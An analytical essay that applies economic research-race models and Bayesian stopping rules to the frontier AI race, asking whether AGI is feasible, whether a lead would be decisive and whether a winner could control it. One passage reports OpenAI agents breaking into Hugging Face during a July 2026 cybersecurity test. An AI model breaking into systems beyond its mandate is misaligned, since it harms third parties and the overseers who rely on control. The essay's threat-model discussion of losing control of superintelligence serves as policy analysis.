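# Racing for a Prize That May Not Exist: Research-Race Models and Frontier AI

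## How economists model a research race

A research race is a contest in which several parties pursue the same discovery and the first to make it gains something that later arrivals do not. Many people who build artificial intelligence (AI) now describe their work this way. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists the leading American contestants, who met President Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026: Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google, whose companies develop AI models, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs AI chips. Among states, the main rivals are the United States and China. Amodei (2026) wrote "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that otherwise argues for slowing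 down.

The goal of the AI race has several names. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds them. Trump has ordered federal agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Amodei calls the goal a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explained as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working together at machine speed. Whoever got there first might hold a decisive lead, an advantage so large and lasting that rivals could not undo it. Others, such as Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, see a more ordinary race for market share and investors' money. The competitors are spending heavily without knowing whether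 a decisive prize exists. Economists have modelled research races since the 1970s, mostly with patents in mind, and began with the easier case in which everyone knows the prize exists.

### The parts of the model

In the simplest version, several players, usually firms, pursue the same discovery. Each firm chooses a level of effort, x, which can stand for researchers, computers or money. A unit of effort costs c, and c may rise when a firm hurries. The first firm to succeed receives a prize worth W and the others receive nothing, which makes the contest winner-take-all. If the runners-up earned something, the prize would be the difference between the winner's reward and theirs.

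Economists use a hazard rate to represent uncertainty about when the discovery will come. The hazard rate is the chance of success per unit of time, given no success so far. If each unit of effort adds λ to the hazard rate, a firm with effort x has a hazard rate of λx, so doubling its effort doubles its chance of success over the next day.

Let X be the firms' total effort, and suppose that one firm's luck doesn't affect another's. The chance that at least one firm has succeeded by time t is then 1 − e^(−λXt), and the average wait for a discovery is 1/(λX). A firm with effort x has a chance x/X of coming first, which is its share of the total effort. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, gives these results in slightly different notation, measuring effort so that λ equals 1.

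### Why rivals rush

A small example shows the effect of rivalry. Two firms compete for a prize worth $240 million, and λ is 0.1 a year. Each can work steadily, with one unit of effort at $6 million a year, or rush, with two units at $18 million a year, which doubles its speed at triple the cost. Both firms stop paying as soon as either succeeds. The numbers are invented, and to keep the sums short, the firms value a dollar next year as much as a dollar today.

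If both firms work steadily, the average wait is five years. Each firm spends $30 million on average for an even chance at $240 million, so its expected gain is $90 million. The same calculation gives the other entries, in millions of dollars, with firm A's expected gain first.

| | B works steadily | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A works steadily** | 90, 90 | 60, 100 |
| **A rushes** | 100, 60 | 75, 75 |

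Firm A does better by rushing, whatever B does. It expects 100 instead of 90 if B is steady, and 75 instead of 60 if B rushes. B faces the same choice, so both rush and each expects 75, although each could have expected 90 if both had been steady. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each gain by informing on the other but end up worse off than if both had kept quiet.

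Both firms rushing is also the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. It is a prediction of what self-interested players will do, and they may well dislike the outcome. In this example, the firms rush only because they are rivals. A firm with no competitor would expect 180 from steady work and 150 from rushing.

A prisoner's dilemma would explain why the head of a company might call for a slowdown while continuing to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without costing them their commercial advantage, and Karpf notes that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably. Each player in such a game would welcome a limit that bound everyone but would gain by racing without one. But the dilemma depends on the numbers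 assumed. If the two firms in the table discounted future money by more than 10% a year, they would both prefer the outcome in which both rush, because the prize would arrive sooner, and they would have no reason to coordinate a slowdown.

### Two effects on everyone else

When A starts to rush against a steady rival, B, A gains 10 and B loses 30. A has no reason to count B's loss. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality. This one pushes firms towards too much effort, because each firm's spending raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances.

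The second externality has the opposite effect. Discoveries help people who did not pay for them, because employees take what they know to new jobs, rivals copy, and later inventors build on the idea. In *Innovation*, a survey of the field, Bryan and Williams (2021) point out that no patent is strong enough to cover inventions merely inspired by the original. A firm that collects only part of the value of its discovery has too little reason to look for it, and a firm that expects to copy the winner has less reason to hurry.

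Theory alone does not show which effect is larger. Bryan and Williams report that the measured returns of research to society are much higher than the returns to the firms that do it, even after allowing for races and for products that merely take customers from rivals. One of the studies they cite estimates that the social return is at least twice the private one. These are averages over many firms and many kinds of research, so they do not show whether a particular race for one very large prize draws in too much effort.

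### What the classic models conclude

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays its whole research bill at the start and cannot get the money back if a rival wins. If r is the rate at which firms discount future money, a firm's expected gain is

λxW / (r + λX) − cx.

An extra competitor lowers every firm's chance of winning but not the cost of a given amount of research, so each firm spends less. Total effort still rises, and the discovery comes sooner on average. Loury found two kinds of waste. When the number of firms is fixed, each spends more than a planner who counted every firm's gains and losses would choose. When firms are free to enter, too many do, because they keep entering until no expected profit is left. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz built a similar model in 1980 but were less sure that too many firms would enter. As Vickers explains,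 a planner might run more or fewer laboratories than the market supports.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how the firms pay. Their firms spend as they go and stop when somebody wins, as in the table above. Apart from any fixed starting cost, the expected gain becomes

(λxW − cx) / (r + λX).

In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm loses the prize when a rival succeeds, but it also stops spending. This reverses one of Loury's results, so each firm works harder when it has more competitors. The two models disagree less than they seem to because, as Vickers warns, effort is a lump sum in Loury's and a rate in Lee and Wilde's, and a firm that spends faster for a shorter time may well spend less in total. In both models, more rivals mean more total effort and an earlier discovery.

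Vickers also modelled firms with both kinds of cost, which pay for laboratories at the outset and for researchers until the race ends. In that case, an extra rival could lead each firm to do more research or less, depending on the details. Frontier AI companies also have both kinds of cost, since they commit money to data centres well ahead and pay for staff and electricity as they go. So the theory does not clearly predict whether one more AI company would make the existing ones spend more.

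Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms adjust their effort over time, up to a final date, and rewarded imitators as well as the winner. If the winner takes all, each firm again works harder when it has more rivals. A larger reward for imitators reduces every firm's effort and can reverse the effect of rivalry. In an example where copying is free and immediate, each firm works less as the number of firms grows. Even then, firms keep doing some research, because their rivals may all fail to succeed before the final date.

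In Reinganum's model, firms increase their effort as the final date approaches, but Vickers traced much of this increase to a quirk in the set-up. The firms discount their costs but not the prize, so the prize becomes steadily more attractive by comparison. When he discounted both and moved the final date far into the future, the firms kept their effort constant, as in Lee and Wilde's model.

### When one side can pull ahead

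None of these models takes past work into account. A firm that has searched for ten years has the same chance of success tomorrow as a newcomer making the same effort. Vickers remarked that they are therefore not strictly models of races. This omission matters for AI. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was the main cause of its faster progress. If so, a firm's current position affects its later chances of success, and a model of the AI race has to allow for leads.

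*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models a race in which a firm's hazard rate of discovery rises with its experience. Two firms compete for a patent that would repay the search if one firm pursued it, but not if both did. One firm starts slightly earlier. If both continue at the same pace, the early starter stays ahead and is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. From then on it will not quit, so the follower would have to. The follower can foresee this, so it drops out at once. This happens however small the head start is, even if the follower's chance of making the discovery first was nearly as good as the leader's.

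Competition survives if the follower has some hope of taking the lead. If the research has several stages, a firm that is behind might get lucky and complete the first stage before its rival. It might also catch up unseen. Fudenberg and colleagues model hidden progress with two firms that advance one or two steps at a time and learn of each other's moves one period late. Taking two steps costs more than twice as much as taking one. Near the finish, firms that are level both take two steps. A firm one step behind sometimes takes two steps and sometimes gives up, and the leader has to guess which. A firm two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then slows to one step at a time. The sooner firms learn of each other's moves, the smaller the lead that ends the contest.

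The models of the later 1980s are less abrupt. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower and effort rises as the gap narrows, so a leader who is far ahead can ease off. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race.

Laboratory experiments in which people play these games have given mixed results. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the Harris and Vickers model and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close behind, and the contest did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. In a more recent experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), players tried hardest when they were level, less hard when they were ahead and least when they were behind, which is much closer to the theory.

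### Enough effort always succeeds

All these models are built on the assumption that the discovery can be made, whether or not anyone can pull ahead. In the step-by-step race of Fudenberg and colleagues, it is certain to arrive after a set number of steps. In the other models, the chance that somebody has succeeded climbs towards 100% as the work goes on.

Reinganum comes closest to dropping the assumption that the innovation can be achieved. Her paper opens by listing what a firm must weigh, including whether the innovation is feasible at all. She suggests reading the final date as the moment when firms become convinced that it is not. But firms do not gradually lose confidence before that date, because each new piece of knowledge is as likely as the last to bring success.

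The probability q that a player assigns to the prize existing stays at 1 throughout the search, and the players learn nothing from failure. The two steady firms in the table expect to wait five years for a discovery, and after twenty years without one, they would still expect to wait five more.

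## Three ways the prize could fail to exist

In the classic models, q is always 1. In the AI race it might be lower, for three reasons. AGI or superintelligence might be impossible to build. It might be possible but give no decisive lead, because rivals soon build the same thing. Or it might give a decisive lead that doesn't benefit the winner, because nobody can control the system.

The prize exists only if none of these is true, so q is the product of three probabilities:

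q = P(someone can build it) × P(the lead is decisive, if someone builds it) × P(the winner keeps control, if the lead is decisive).

Someone who puts these at 80%, 50% and 50% has a q of 20%, and so does someone who puts them at 20%, 100% and 100%. The two agree on the odds of a prize but have reason to behave quite differently.

### Why the reason matters

The table below shows firm A's expected gain, in millions of dollars, when each of the two firms in the earlier example can either work steadily, at $6 million a year, or stay out. The numbers are again invented. In the ordinary race, the first firm to succeed collects $240 million. The other rows change what success brings. If the discovery is impossible, the firms give up after five years. If rivals can copy it, the winner still collects $240 million but the other firm collects $230 million, so the prize is only $10 million. If nobody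 can control it, success costs each firm $240 million, whoever succeeds.

| | Both work | Only A works | Only B works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary race** | 90 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| **The discovery is impossible** | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rivals can copy it** | 205 | 180 | 230 | 0 |
| **Nobody can control it** | −270 | −300 | −240 | 0 |

If the discovery is impossible, A should stay out, and B's choice doesn't affect A. If rivals can copy the discovery, A gains most when B does the work, so A should work only if B won't. A also has no reason to hurry, since rushing against a steady B would cut its gain from 205 to about 177. If nobody can control the discovery, A should again stay out, and would pay up to $240 million to keep B out too.

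So a company that thinks AGI is impossible can ignore a rival's new data centre. A company that expects to copy the rival's AGI should welcome the data centre, and one that expects AGI to escape control should try to stop the project.

### Not knowing when, or who

Doubt about whether the prize exists is different from doubt about when the discovery will come or who will make it. The classic models include uncertainty about timing and the winner, but in them somebody succeeds if the work goes on long enough.

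Now suppose the discovery is possible only with probability p. The chance that somebody has succeeded by time t becomes p(1 − e^(−λXt)), which levels off at p instead of climbing to 1. A firm with effort x has a chance px/X of ever winning, and these chances sum to p across all firms.

If the players' chances of winning in a race model always add up to 1, the model leaves out the case in which nobody can win, however its uncertainty is described.

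### A model in which somebody always wins

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out to include doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or pause. Pausing makes a state's own system completely safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system.

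A safe win is worth 1. Losing to a rival whose system stays under control is worth 1 − v, where v is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. (Roussel and colleagues write it as W.) An uncontrolled superintelligence costs both states C, which can be greater than 1. The frontrunner's lead in capability is Δ, and σ stands for what the paper calls technological uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

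P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races against a pausing rival gets a boost, B = 0.15/σ, which raises its chance of winning from P to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)).

From these pieces, Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a loss of control must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. If its rival pauses, a state whose chance of winning is P does better to pause as well when

C ≥ (v/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1.

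If two states are evenly matched and the winner takes all, P is one half and v is 1. When σ is 0.1, a mutual pause is then stable if C is at least about 1.6, meaning that losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. When σ is 0.2, this threshold falls to about 0.8. The value of C at which a state would pause even if its rival kept racing falls further, from about 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues conclude that doubt about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range of conditions under which a pause can hold.

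But the formula gives the laggard a 1 − P chance of winning. The two chances add up to 1 for every value of σ, so somebody always builds superintelligence. (A RAND model from the same year has a similar limitation, since it assumes that exactly one country develops AGI.) If the frontrunner's lead is 0.2, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts its chance from 88% to 73% and raises the laggard's from 12% to 27%. As σ grows, both chances approach 50%. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible should lower both sides' chances, but here the laggard's more than doubles, so σ measures uncertainty about who will win.

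The noise does make a pause easier, because it makes cutting corners less useful. Racing against an equal who has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2.

To add real doubt to the model, let superintelligence be possible with probability p, and suppose that if it is impossible, both states end up in the same position whether they raced or not. The difference in value between racing and pausing is then p times what it was before. It gets smaller but never changes sign, so every threshold stays where it was and doubt about feasibility has no effect on the choice. Doubt begins to matter once racing has a cost that a state cannot recover, such as the price of data centres. A state then races only if p times the gain from racing exceeds that cost, so doubt favours a pause. The conclusion of Roussel and colleagues doesn't follow from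 their formula, though it may well be right.

The model handles the other two ways of losing the prize better. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for evenly matched states from 1.6 to 0.8, and if winning brings no advantage, both states always pause. The model includes loss of control through C and the 15% risk.

### Can anyone build it?

Of the three doubts, the one about capability has weakened the most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model launched in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Astra had also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Those solutions are strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what people have already written, because there was no answer to repeat. They are weaker evidence about work whose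 results nobody can easily check.

The research group Epoch AI has tested that kind of work on its own staff's tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged AI models by the standards the group applies to human work. An attempt in February had failed on every task. By October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including newer versions of both. None of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

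Whether AGI already exists therefore depends on the definition. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI said AGI had arrived. Hong's results are hard to reconcile with that claim if AGI has to match a competent employee across a whole job. But the scores rose so much within a year that they also give little support to the view that machines will never reach that level.

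Other evidence concerns the speed of progress. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's loss figures and argued that progress in prediction is key to understanding progress in AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. They found that loss on OpenAI's own code had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

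There are several reasons to be cautious about the jump. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of saved-up research at once, which would mean the jump is mostly catching up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress then came from the later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, although Mowshowitz doubts it.

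Even if the acceleration is real, it is stronger evidence about when superintelligence might arrive than about whether it is possible. Someone who already thinks it possible should expect it sooner if loss is falling fast. But the whole curve is also consistent with progress later stalling at some level.

### Would the leader stay ahead?

The gaps between leading developers are small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index of capabilities and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, though Fable was ahead in software engineering. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. They trail the best public American models by some months, though the leading American companies also have stronger models they have not released.

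Leads have also changed hands. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist wrote that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and that this put the company in front. Anthropic's progress sped up by about as much in late 2025, and it caught up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. Power might depend on the size of the gap between rivals, so that a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who favour racing seem to assume instead that reaching some level gives a state power over everyone below it, including a rival just one level down.

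Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons why a large gap would be hard to open. If each further advance takes more computing power and data than the last, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. Followers can train their models on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's model outright. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop a determined effort by a major state. A state that thought it was about to lose might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. If no decisive lead is available, they add, the competition has no finishing line and so isn't a race in the proper sense, just as countries don't race to a final level of GDP.

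For a state, the lead would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observes that superintelligence could not give a decisive military advantage over a nuclear power that could still credibly threaten to retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI might remove that threat by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or by building a leak-proof missile defence, but also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

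The main counterargument is that AI may speed up AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a system able to design better training methods could build a better successor, which could do the same, and that a large lead might follow. There is now some evidence of such a process. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that the company's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR judged that AI was probably the main reason progress had stayed at the faster pace, but withheld the evidence for this from the public version.

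Research also needs computing power for experiments, so Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers perhaps ten times as productive to double overall progress. If the effect compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. nostalgebraist offers a more mundane explanation, that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models about a year after OpenAI did.

A compounding speed-up could make a lag of a few months matter more. If progress runs at twice its old speed, a rival six months behind lacks what used to be a year's worth of advances. At ten times the speed, it lacks five years' worth. But the leader keeps that advantage only if its rivals cannot soon copy its methods or automate their own research. Leads so far appear to have been short, but nearly all the evidence comes from years when people did most of the research, so it is a weak guide to what would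 happen once research is automated.

### Could the winner control it?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is higher if it would give a decisive lead, though they take no position on how large that risk is. A system that could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power would be a mortal danger to the state that built it if it stopped obeying. A decisive lead also probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match or disrupt gradual gains. A sudden jump leaves little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on the previous system may fail on a much stronger one. Racing adds to the risk by drawing people away from work on control.

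Whatever makes the prize more valuable also makes it harder to keep, so the three probabilities that make up q are not independent. An estimate of how likely developers are to control advanced AI in general would be too optimistic for AI that gives its owner a decisive lead.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race despite the risk of losing control. The United States is 90% confident that it could control a superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. Racing carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so the United States races. If it were sure that China would hold back too, it would hold back.

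They call this a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In the two firms' prisoner's dilemma, each firm rushed no matter what its rival did, so a promise by one to go slowly would only have encouraged the other. In a trust dilemma, one state's promise to hold back is enough to get the other to hold back too, provided the other can verify it.

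Direct evidence on control is more limited than evidence on capability. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra considers the break-in much less important news about AI risk than the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), cited "our uncertainties about alignment", or doubts about whether AI systems will act as people intend, as a reason not to let AI improve itself without human oversight.

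Such incidents and admissions show that control of present systems is imperfect, but they can't show whether a superintelligence can be controlled. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, nothing can settle that question before sufficiently capable systems exist, and researchers expect most current methods to work only up to some level of capability.

### What experts disagree about

Surveys of researchers mostly ask about timing. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results in a journal in October 2025. The median forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047 and that all human labour would be automated by 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that these dates were 13 and 48 years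 earlier, respectively, than in a survey conducted one year before. Changing the wording of a question could move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

A median date also gives little information about feasibility. One researcher might give an even chance by 2047 because she is certain that AI will outperform people some day and is unsure only when. Another might give the same answer because he thinks there is a 50% chance that it will happen by then and a 50% chance that it never will.

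The researchers' estimated dates are outdated, because they answered before reasoning models appeared in 2024 and well before the mathematical results of 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power pointed to AGI in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. Even those forecasts came before GPT-6 Astra and the fall in OpenAI's loss.

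The same survey also asked about danger, and newer results have not dated those answers as much. The field was divided. Roussel and colleagues, who used the survey in choosing their 15% risk, report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome.

More information might not lead the experts to agree. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On whether AI threatens human survival, the two sides disagreed about what causes what and what will happen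 next, but rarely about present facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers, but the method shows which step of an argument a speaker rejects.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. If either is right, there is no prize for coming first. But a developer that falls behind can wait and copy the leader if LeCun is right, whereas it has to hope that the leader stops if Yampolskiy is right.

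## How effort changes as a search goes on without success

A searcher who is unsure whether the prize exists loses a little confidence with each day of failure, because failure is certain if there is no prize and only possible if there is one. Failure does not change the confidence of a searcher who is already sure that the prize exists. How quickly confidence falls, and how the searcher should respond, depend on how hard the task would be, what it costs and who else is trying.

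### Learning from failure

Let q again be the probability that the prize exists, and let λ be the hazard rate that one unit of effort adds if it does. Z is all firms' total effort so far, measured in firm-years. A firm-year is one firm making one unit of effort for a year.

If the prize exists, the chance that Z firm-years of work all fail is e^(−λZ). If it doesn't, they are bound to fail. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then turns the prior (the probability before the search) into the posterior (the probability after it):

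posterior = q·e^(−λZ) / (1 − q + q·e^(−λZ)).

The numerator is the chance that the prize exists but everyone has missed it so far. The denominator is the chance that no one has found it, either because everyone has missed it or because it doesn't exist.

The calculation is easier with odds, meaning the chance that the prize exists divided by the chance that it doesn't. After Z firm-years of search without success, the odds are multiplied by e^(−λZ), where λ is the rate at which each firm would succeed if the prize existed. If λ is 0.2 a year, the odds halve about every three and a half firm-years.

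| Failed effort (firm-years) | Posterior from a 50% prior | Posterior from a 90% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 12% | 55% |
| 15 | 4.7% | 31% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 14% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 5.7% |

The optimist needs eleven firm-years of failure just to reach the point where the other searcher began.

Failure is stronger evidence that a task is impossible when success would have come quickly if the task were possible. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) compares two tasks that a firm is 90% sure are possible. If each attempt at a possible task has a 10% chance of success, fifty failures reduce the firm's confidence to about 4%. If each attempt has a 1% chance, fifty failures reduce it only to about 84%.

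The same applies to forecasts of AGI. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that AGI is possible. If it is possible, one expects it to take two years on average and the other expects twenty. After two years without AGI, the first should lower their estimate to 27% and the second only to about 48%. People who expect AGI soon should therefore lower their estimates the most when it doesn't arrive.

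### When to stop

Suppose that a unit of effort costs c a year, however much a firm buys, and that success is worth W. Over a very short time dt, one unit of effort costs c·dt and succeeds with probability posterior × λ·dt. The work is worth doing as long as posterior × λW is greater than c, so the searcher should stop when

posterior = c / (λW).

To decide whether to continue, a searcher only needs to compare the expected value of the next day's work with its cost. The search goes on only if it hasn't yet succeeded, and each day without success makes future success look less likely. So if another day's work isn't worth its cost today, it will be worth even less tomorrow. Money already spent doesn't affect the decision.

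Rivals do not change the threshold either, provided that results arrive at once. The chance that two firms succeed in the same instant is negligible, so the last bit of effort is worth as much to a competitor as to a monopolist. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, prove this for a race in which investors take turns. With no delay in results, competing investors and a single funding agency both spend at the full rate until confidence reaches the same threshold, and then stop for good. (They set the prize to 1, so their threshold is simply the cost divided by λ.)

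If λ = 0.2 a year, c = $10 million a year and W = $1,000 million, the threshold is 10 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 5%. At 6%, another firm-year is still worth funding, because it costs $10 million and offers roughly a 1.2% chance of $1,000 million, which is worth $12 million.

Writing s for the stopping threshold and solving the updating formula for Z gives the amount of failure it takes to get there:

Z = (1/λ) × ln[ q(1 − s) / ((1 − q)s) ].

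Searchers with a prior of 50% stop after about 14.7 firm-years, and those with a prior of 90% stop after about 25.7. The first figure could mean one firm working for almost fifteen years or ten firms working for about a year and a half, as long as each firm sees the others' failures.

With the 50% prior, there is a 47% chance that somebody finds the prize and a 50% chance that it doesn't exist. In the remaining 2.6% of cases, the prize exists but everyone gives up before finding it.

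The threshold depends on there being a prize for coming first. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a search without one. Each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may never pay. Once the risky option pays for one player, the others know that it can pay for them too, so each would like somebody else to do the testing. Keller and colleagues found that the players test too little, and that there is no equilibrium in which everyone keeps testing until confidence falls to a fixed level and then quits. An AI company that expects to copy its rivals is more like these players than like a firm in a winner-take-all race.

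### When the prize is enormous

People who expect superintelligence to give a decisive lead usually value that lead far more than any ordinary patent. If W in the example rises a thousandfold, to $1 trillion, the threshold drops from 5% to 0.005%.

After thirty firm-years of failure, a searcher who began with a 50% belief that the prize exists would put the chance at about 0.25%. Searchers for the smaller prize would have stopped long before then. But another firm-year of work towards the trillion-dollar prize would still be worth about $495 million and cost only $10 million, so searchers for that prize would continue.

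Each tenfold increase in the prize adds only about 11.5 firm-years of searching, because confidence falls exponentially. From a 50% prior, the trillion-dollar search ends after about 49.5 firm-years, a little over three times as long as the original one. Ten firms would reach that point in about five years. If costs grow in proportion to the prize, the threshold doesn't change. At $10 billion a firm-year, firms seeking the trillion-dollar prize would again stop when their confidence fell to 5%.

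Searchers persist much longer if they are unsure how hard the task is than if they are unsure whether it is possible at all. So far λ has been either 0.2 or zero. Suppose instead that it could be any positive number, with small values likelier than large ones and an average of 0.2 (an exponential distribution). Failure then shifts belief towards small values of λ, and the expected hazard rate after Z firm-years is 1 / (5 + Z). With the original $1,000 million prize, searching remains worthwhile for 95 firm-years, and with the trillion-dollar prize for almost 100,000. These figures come from a simple calculation, not a published result.

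### Slowing down gradually

In the examples so far, firms work at full effort and then stop completely. This follows from the assumption that every unit of effort costs the same. If working faster costs more per unit of effort, a firm that is losing confidence can save a lot by slowing down.

In *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, Malueg and Tsutsui (1997) let firms choose their speed without knowing the hazard rate. As time passes without a discovery, the firms become more pessimistic, spend less and may leave the race. For given beliefs, more competitors tend to make each firm work harder. But more competitors also change how quickly firms become pessimistic, so Malueg and Tsutsui could not say in general whether each firm works harder at any given time in a more crowded race.

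They relied mostly on numerical simulations. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, found an exact solution for a similar model. (Hussain's p₀ is the probability that the prize does *not* exist, so it equals 1 − q. Klein and colleagues use the same symbol for the probability that it does.) In Hussain's model, doubling a firm's research effort quadruples its cost. With n firms, each chooses

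effort = posterior × [2(n − 1) / (2n − 1)] × λW·e^(rt),

where r is the discount rate and t is the time since the race began. Everything after the posterior is the effort that the firm would make if it were certain of the prize. A firm that is 50% confident therefore works half as hard as a certain one, and a firm that is 10% confident works a tenth as hard.

Spending falls faster than effort because it is proportional to the square of effort. At 50% confidence, a firm spends a quarter of what it would spend at full confidence, and at 10% it spends a hundredth. If costs were constant, it would still spend the full amount in both cases. Predicting how AI companies would react to disappointment would require knowing how much more they pay for the last researcher or chip than for the first.

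In Hussain's model, firms never quit completely, because a very small effort costs almost nothing. In Malueg and Tsutsui's model, firms also pay a fixed amount for as long as they stay in the race, so they have a reason to leave.

In Hussain's model, effort per firm eventually settles at r/(nλ) instead of dying out, and Hussain suggests that this could explain why some scientists kept working on cold fusion. But the result comes from the same quirk in discounting that Vickers found in Reinganum's model. The quirk makes the prize look better over time, which eventually offsets the firms' growing pessimism. Setting r to zero removes the quirk, and effort then falls towards zero.

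### More rivals, faster disappointment

The bracket in Hussain's formula rises with the number of firms, from two-thirds with two firms towards 1 with very many. A firm with more rivals has less to gain by going slowly, because somebody else is likely to take the prize first. So at the start of the race, when all firms are equally hopeful, each firm works harder if it has more rivals.

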